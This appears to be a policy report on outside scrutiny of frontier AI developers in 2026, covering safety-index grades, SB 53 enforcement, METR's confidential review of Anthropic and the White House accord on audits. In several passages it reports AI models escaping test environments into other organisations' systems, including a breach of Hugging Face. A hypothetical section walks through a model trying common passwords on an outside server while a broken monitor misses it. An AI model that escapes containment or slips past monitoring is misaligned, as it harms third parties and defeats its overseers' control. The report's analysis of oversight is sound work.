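Small changes between the December and July editions mean little, because the panel gained a member and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's July average was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss, but some of its lower grade may reflect how little information it gave the institute. It did not return the survey in July, for the first time since the first edition.

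The December edition had already found a wide gap between the three leaders and everyone else, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed partly to limited disclosure and weak evidence of systematic safety work. Both explanations are plausible, but a grade based on documents can't separate them. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

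The panel's criticisms are better supported when the fault lies in the text itself. Its members noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, that Google DeepMind does not make clear which internal body could stop a release against executives' wishes, and that xAI's framework does not link crossing a threshold to a decision about release. They also complained that few thresholds contain numbers, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Asking the companies questions also produced some facts that a company might not volunteer in a launch announcement. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its model was already in broad use inside the company before outside testing finished.

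The institute is not a neutral examiner. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk from AI, and several of its graders share that concern. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the July results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Some of the indicators reflect these views. The evidence for information sharing includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could run its tests very well and still look worse on information sharing because it disagrees with the institute about policy.

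Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because the businesses that use those models add whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about some of the safeguard grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### Companies that rewrite their pledges

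The most serious finding of the July 2026 edition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. The institute identifies the documents involved in its evidence.

| Company | Text in force in June 2026 | Change, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | A commitment to pause alone became a commitment to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
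| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | The pause commitments of earlier versions no longer have effect |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | The pause commitments are weaker |

The reviewers say Anthropic's change came in version 3.0 of its policy. Their comments on Google DeepMind and Meta are much less specific. OpenAI's text may be a real retreat, though not a new one, since it was already eight months old when the December 2025 edition came out.

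Axios reported no reply to this finding from any of the four, but their public statements suggest a possible answer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All of them attached the condition that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

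There is a reasonable argument for that condition, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it makes the pledge much harder to monitor. An outsider could check a simple promise to pause at a given threshold by looking at one company's conduct, but this one can lapse because of something a rival did, or is said to have done. The institute points out that the proposals for a joint pause also don't specify what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide.

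The rewriting seems to have done the companies little harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their December grades and Meta's went up, although the panel's members said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies had improved in other ways, and the panel still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five published. Still, if the most critical outside scorers barely lower a company's grade for dropping a pledge, the embarrassment that is supposed to make companies keep voluntary commitments can't be very strong.

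Companies can also revise their pledges, so a scorer who checks a company's conduct only against the current text will find nothing wrong if the company removed a commitment just before breaking it. To notice the change, someone has to keep the old versions and compare them with the new ones.

### How far the scorers agree

Wang and colleagues and the institute's panel both assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, eighteen months apart and using different methods. Their rankings of the four differ only in the order of the top two. Wang and colleagues also found that their results largely matched those of the journalist Melissa Heikkilä. In 2024, she had asked the first seven White House signatories how they were keeping their promises, and six answered.

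This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All the scorers depend heavily on what the companies say about themselves, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well with all of them. Some scorers also share materials. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel did only the grading. If SaferAI overlooked a document, the panel may well have overlooked it too.

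Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83%, while the panel gave it a C. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised, and the panel asked whether its practices were good enough.

Experts also interpret the same evidence differently when there is little of it. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some panel members found almost nothing to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. The lack of reports might mean that employees can safely speak up or that none of them dares to, and public documents will rarely show which.

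### California makes companies' frameworks binding

In most places, outsiders who catch a company ignoring its own framework can only publish the fact, but in California they can now allege that the company broke the law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance and protects whistleblowers.

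The state did not create an inspectorate for these duties. SB 53 also has no section on third-party audits, unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends on someone noticing a breach, and much of the evidence is in documents the companies write.

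The companies also still write most of the standard, and their versions differ. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework, published that August, refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework, with figures close to those in SB 53, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause pledge and deals with more extreme risks. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic's best-known promises may not be covered by the law at all.

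The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the law less than six weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report that came with the model, says this was the first launch the company had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

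OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, including some against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release. If so, the company had not followed its own framework, and since January that could be illegal. Nolan (2026) describes the accusation and the company's answer in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

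OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

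The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, so the company could not be sure. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. He is not entirely independent of the other critics, since Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven graders of the AI Safety Index.

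The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. A company that explains what its rule means in the document announcing a release is interpreting the rule in its own case. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the safeguards themselves, because the answer depends partly on tests and expert judgements inside OpenAI. An awkward lesson for other companies is that a precise framework is easier to break than a vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out how little the law demands. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

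Nolan describes a public accusation, not a lawsuit, and there is no sign that the Midas Project made a formal filing. If an investigation confirmed the claim, penalties could run into millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public outcome appears to have followed by early December 2026. A private inquiry may be under way, or the state may have looked at the claim and dropped it. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone with legal power has examined the evidence.

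In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. But SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Outsiders again have very little evidence about whether OpenAI then followed its own framework.

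OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and reaching confidential information. This kind of incident had embarrassed OpenAI shortly before it made the request.

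SB 53 remains in force, and New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar duties. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which seeks a single national policy on AI, threatens all three. In *Trust but Verify*, published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the implementation of the California law as unfinished, with choices ahead that will matter well beyond the state. One concerns the third-party audits that SB 53 left out, which Wiener has predicted could return under California's next governor.

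## Expert review with access to confidential company records

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for limiting access to its model weights because they found no public document describing such a limit. A reviewer inside the company could have asked for the list of people able to open the weights, checked whether their jobs required it, and searched the access logs for unauthorized users.

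Some failures do not show up in policy documents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. The company afterwards revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. A reviewer with access to the classifiers' logs might have caught the problem sooner, though Anthropic's own staff did not.

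*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies have good reasons to keep some of these details secret, so the paper proposes that independent experts read the confidential records and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust those conclusions without seeing the evidence.

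Expert reviews with access to confidential company records were still rare at the end of 2025. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) noted that developers commissioned outside tests of particular capabilities and held security certificates. They found little evidence that outsiders checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

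### Designing a compliance review

In a third-party compliance review, an independent outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses the choices involved in such a review. It leaves aside whether the framework is adequate, which would require a separate adequacy review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

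No existing type of firm has all the skills the job needs. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and keep secrets for banks and defence clients, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo know the models well, but they are small and, when Homewood and colleagues wrote, had never done a compliance review. Law firms are good at investigations and can often protect their findings under attorney-client privilege, which is useful to the company but not obviously to the public. Homewood and colleagues favour combining an accounting firm with AI specialists, but warn that shared responsibility can leave nobody clearly accountable for a mistake.

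The reviewer also needs information from the company. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which can be illustrated with the promise about model weights. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, would show who is supposed to control access. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, would show how staff request access. Operational information, including staff interviews, would show whether people follow that procedure, and technical information, such as monitoring systems and code, would show whether the computers enforce it.

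The reviewer then has to decide what counts as compliance. The simplest method is to read the framework as written. A second is to turn each promise into specific controls and check whether each one exists. For model weights, one control might require a manager's written approval for every person with access. A third is to describe the company's processes and rate how mature they are. If a promise is too vague for any of these methods, the reviewer may have to report that compliance can't be determined. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about when OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A reviewer writing controls in advance would have had to ask that question before the release.

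Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and AI evaluator | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Information | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
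| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Some actions wait for compliance in a few key areas | Some actions wait for compliance in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist package is cheap and exposes few secrets, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. A company could fail such a review and still truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed it.

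Even a thorough review can go wrong. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, and employees may withhold information. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees stay silent, including fear of retaliation, a belief that nothing will change, and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. But employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. Private interviews and clear rules on what staff may say make such disclosures more likely.

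Reviewers can also create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues mention an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Attackers nevertheless stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. According to its *Updates*, METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

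### Four levels of assurance

When an outsider reviews a company, readers also need to know how many of the company's claims the reviewer accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The third column of the table below applies them to the hypothetical developer from the start of the report, which promised to test whether its models help with biological weapons.

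| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | The model gave no substantial help in the tests, assuming the company's information was accurate | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential material and fewer company statements | The company also manages this risk elsewhere, such as when its staff use unreleased models | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
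| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's relevant systems and processes | The claim holds throughout the company, although serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty as well | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The first two levels could catch an honest mistake or a neglected procedure, but they can't rule out a concealed breach. A company determined to cheat could give the auditor a safer version of the model or leave the worst results out of the files. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and calls for research and pilot projects to make the top two levels possible.

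The paper also points out that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's objections

METR's work with Anthropic is the fullest public example of confidential review so far. It began with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see the material withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

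A later review was much more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated AI research, the use of AI to build better AI. If that process speeds up enough, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions gave it little value as evidence about overall risk.

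Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low", though ai.rud.is notes that it did so with less conviction than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

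The dispute with METR is over how Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

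The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its doubt, so a reader would have thought the company was confident it had not reached two. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have found this discrepancy by reading only the public version.

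In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

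Before publishing, Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and opened with a note about the model's conflict of interest. A model can read far more in that time than any human reviewer, but Anthropic built this one, chose it for the review and wrote its instructions.

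### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published a second, larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR set out to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the acceleration came from AI, not to review compliance. But a threshold for accelerating research is hard to apply without such a measurement.

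METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered several unreleased Anthropic models, three of which had finished training between July and October.

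The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
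| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. METR offers two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both are possible, and how much of the acceleration is real depends on which is correct. METR's team did not entirely agree about the results, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

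According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its technical report on the Haiku 5.5 model. METR said this was because it had included newer models that the public had not seen. An outsider working only from released products could not have included them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls that number very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, and that its fully autonomous contributions were still limited.

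METR's estimate and Anthropic's August statement measure different things, so the estimate alone does not refute the statement. Anthropic compared research with AI's help to research without it, while METR compared current progress with that of an earlier period, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, on the simplest arithmetic its contribution is a factor of about 1.8, still below two. But the earlier period already included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. METR's criticism of the August report is stronger when it rests on what Anthropic wrote in private.

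### From test scores to actual research

METR limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks", where a clear goal makes success easy to check. The index consists of such tasks, so METR warns that it may overstate real improvement. Much of a researcher's work is harder to score, such as choosing which idea to pursue or noticing that a result looks wrong. METR also considered whether progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the current rate look more impressive than it is. METR could also have underestimated progress, if automating more research tasks speeds it up further.

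In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

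METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it said it lacked confidence in this forecast, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. METR learned a great deal about what was happening inside Anthropic from the confidential records, but the test scores were still not a direct measure of research.

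### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether important findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

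Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a fuller explanation, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that withholding this information made METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

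The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the risk being studied. The redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider can't tell which concern led to any particular one. An independent reviewer with full access could check each redaction against the stated reason, but nothing in the published account suggests that anyone did.

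The cuts matter more because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR said that this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have read the same data differently. METR also said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Companies have sometimes cut less than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

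### The November filing

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in its amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from its current models.

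Anthropic therefore does not concede in the filing that existing models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in a comment that appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by METR's report, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy looked already crossed. Anthropic's account is harder for outsiders to test because it depends on forecasts about models they have never used.

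The filing came five days after METR published its two studies, but the timing does not show that the studies led to the filing. McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about a threshold it expects to reach.

### Who pays, who grants access and who approves publication

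METR's funding is unusually independent of AI companies. It relies on donations, has never taken funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need any particular company's fees to survive. It does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models, in amounts it calls significant. For the Anthropic study, it mostly used them to analyse data.

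A commercial auditor would find it harder to stay independent. Homewood and colleagues warn that a small reviewer with one very large client has an especially strong reason to keep that client happy, and that a firm may also want to sell other services to the company it reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly reviewer, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. The paper also proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

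An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a company, because its influence and much of its research require access. A company that dislikes a review can decline to arrange another. Anthropic invited METR in, though no law required it to. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access usually rests on individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that the developer can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work.

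METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May 2026, yet by mid-August it had access to more of the company's data than ever. McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. This is believable because those conclusions were uncomfortable for a company about to sell shares. But Anthropic had already built a reputation on safety, and a company with less to gain from looking open might not invite a critic back.

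Control over publication is the weakest part of the arrangement. The right to disclose redactions stops a company from pretending that nothing is missing, but readers still don't see the missing evidence, and the company can still decide how persuasive a published conclusion will look. OpenAI reviewed METR's public evaluation of its GPT-5 model, and METR left out some details, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, a METR staff member, said that none of these cuts affected the conclusions, and considered company review reasonable for a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". By that standard, the November redactions are harder to defend if governments or investors want to treat METR's study as formal oversight.

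### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI showed that talking can be risky. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

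The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

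Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak's job included talking to METR but Korbak shared something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to judge, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep at least the messages confidential.

The dispute's effect on future reviews depends only partly on who is right. Homewood and colleagues had identified confidentiality agreements as a reason for employees to censor themselves, and anyone at OpenAI who wants to raise a concern with an evaluator now has this case to consider. Written rules, agreed before a review begins, could set out what staff may tell the evaluator and through which channels. Such rules would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

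There was no public sign that OpenAI stopped cooperating with METR. On 22 October METR announced the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities. METR did not give the dates of the exercise in its summary, so the work may have taken place before the dismissals.

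## The White House accord of September 2026: company-hired auditors and board committees

METR could study Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside only because each company invited it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to make outside assessment a regular part of how they control their models. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general.

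The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which government statements now list as SpaceX because the two have merged. Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch that produced the accord, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The head of Microsoft, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Palantir had made the White House commitments of 2023.

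### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It asks each company for four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models must not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
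2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The line about hacking reflects recent events. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models left a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

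The four layers can fairly be treated as promises, because the text ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Eastland points out that the text uses "should" when it describes companies putting the layers in place, which sounds like advice.

### How a broken monitor could go unreported

Suppose a developer tests a new model in a closed environment. A monitoring program reads the record of every network connection the model attempts and raises an alarm if one leads outside. An engineer updates the test software, and the new version records one type of connection in a file that the program doesn't read. The program raises no alarms for six weeks, although in the fourth week the model reaches another company's server and tries to log in with a list of common passwords, without success.

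The staff who run the control see nothing wrong, because a well-behaved model would also produce no alarms.

The internal team could find the gap by making forbidden connections on purpose and checking whether the alarm goes off. If it only confirms that the program is running, it will miss the gap. Suppose the team runs this test at the end of the sixth week and has the program repaired. It has then fixed the problem in the ordinary sense, possibly without opening the unread file.

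The external auditor arrives two months later. The program now works, so if asked whether the controls are operating as intended, the auditor could truthfully say yes. The accord gives the auditor no right to see the team's records of past failures, which it would need to learn about the six weeks, or the file, which it would need to learn about the passwords.

If the gap appears in any report that reaches the board committee, a director can ask what the model did while nobody was watching. That is probably the most likely way anyone would discover the password attempt. The committee must then make sure management fixes the problem, but it does not have to tell anyone outside the company.

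The accord therefore does not require the company to inform the government or the public at any of the four layers. They might still find out. The owner of the server might notice the failed logins, though it would have little reason to suspect an AI model. State laws require developers to report some critical incidents, but California's did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which was far worse than this one. A federal demand of October 2026, described below, calls for companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. It would seem to cover the password attempt, if the company had found it, but perhaps not six weeks of broken monitoring.

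The board committee could matter more when employees have already seen the danger. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A committee that hears directly from the internal team would let such employees raise concerns without going through executives who want to move faster.

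### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines, but the six companies agreed on some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
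| 31 December 2026 | Have an outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards that these controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, who will check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce, so it is the only one the public could notice was missing on 1 January. A company could hire an auditor, or fail to, without saying so publicly.

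Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards. There may be a good reason for this, since an experienced auditor could help to write the standards, but it would then be assessing its own work. The board committee is to meet by the day the standards are due. An auditor hired in late December is unlikely to have finished much by then, so the directors will probably base their first review on what the company's own staff tell them. The commitment to hold that meeting is also the weakest of the five, because the companies "will aim" to do it, in the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

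LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. Stan's description fits better, since LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

### What the auditor would audit

According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord does not specify the auditor's qualifications, independence from the company or test methods, or whether anyone will publish the results. The accord also sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

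The missing standard is perhaps the most important of these gaps. "Operating as intended" means as the company intended, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed. The minimum standards due in January might help, but the companies will apparently write them, and the White House has not said whether all six will share one set or whether outsiders will see them. The accord also does not specify what access auditors must have. An auditor who reads only policies and one who can search the logs would both meet its terms, although only the second would have had much chance of finding the broken monitor.

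The accord sets no date for the audit itself, so a company that hired a firm on 30 December and left the audit unfinished through 2027 would have met its deadline.

Neither the accord nor the December statement names an auditor, but some companies may already have candidates. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The accord refers to partnering with an auditor or evaluator, while the December statement refers to hiring an auditor. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a company could partner with it but could hardly hire it. It is unclear whether the difference in wording is deliberate.

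Politics could also narrow the choice of auditors. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some of the distrusted groups have nonetheless met with the government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

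### The task force

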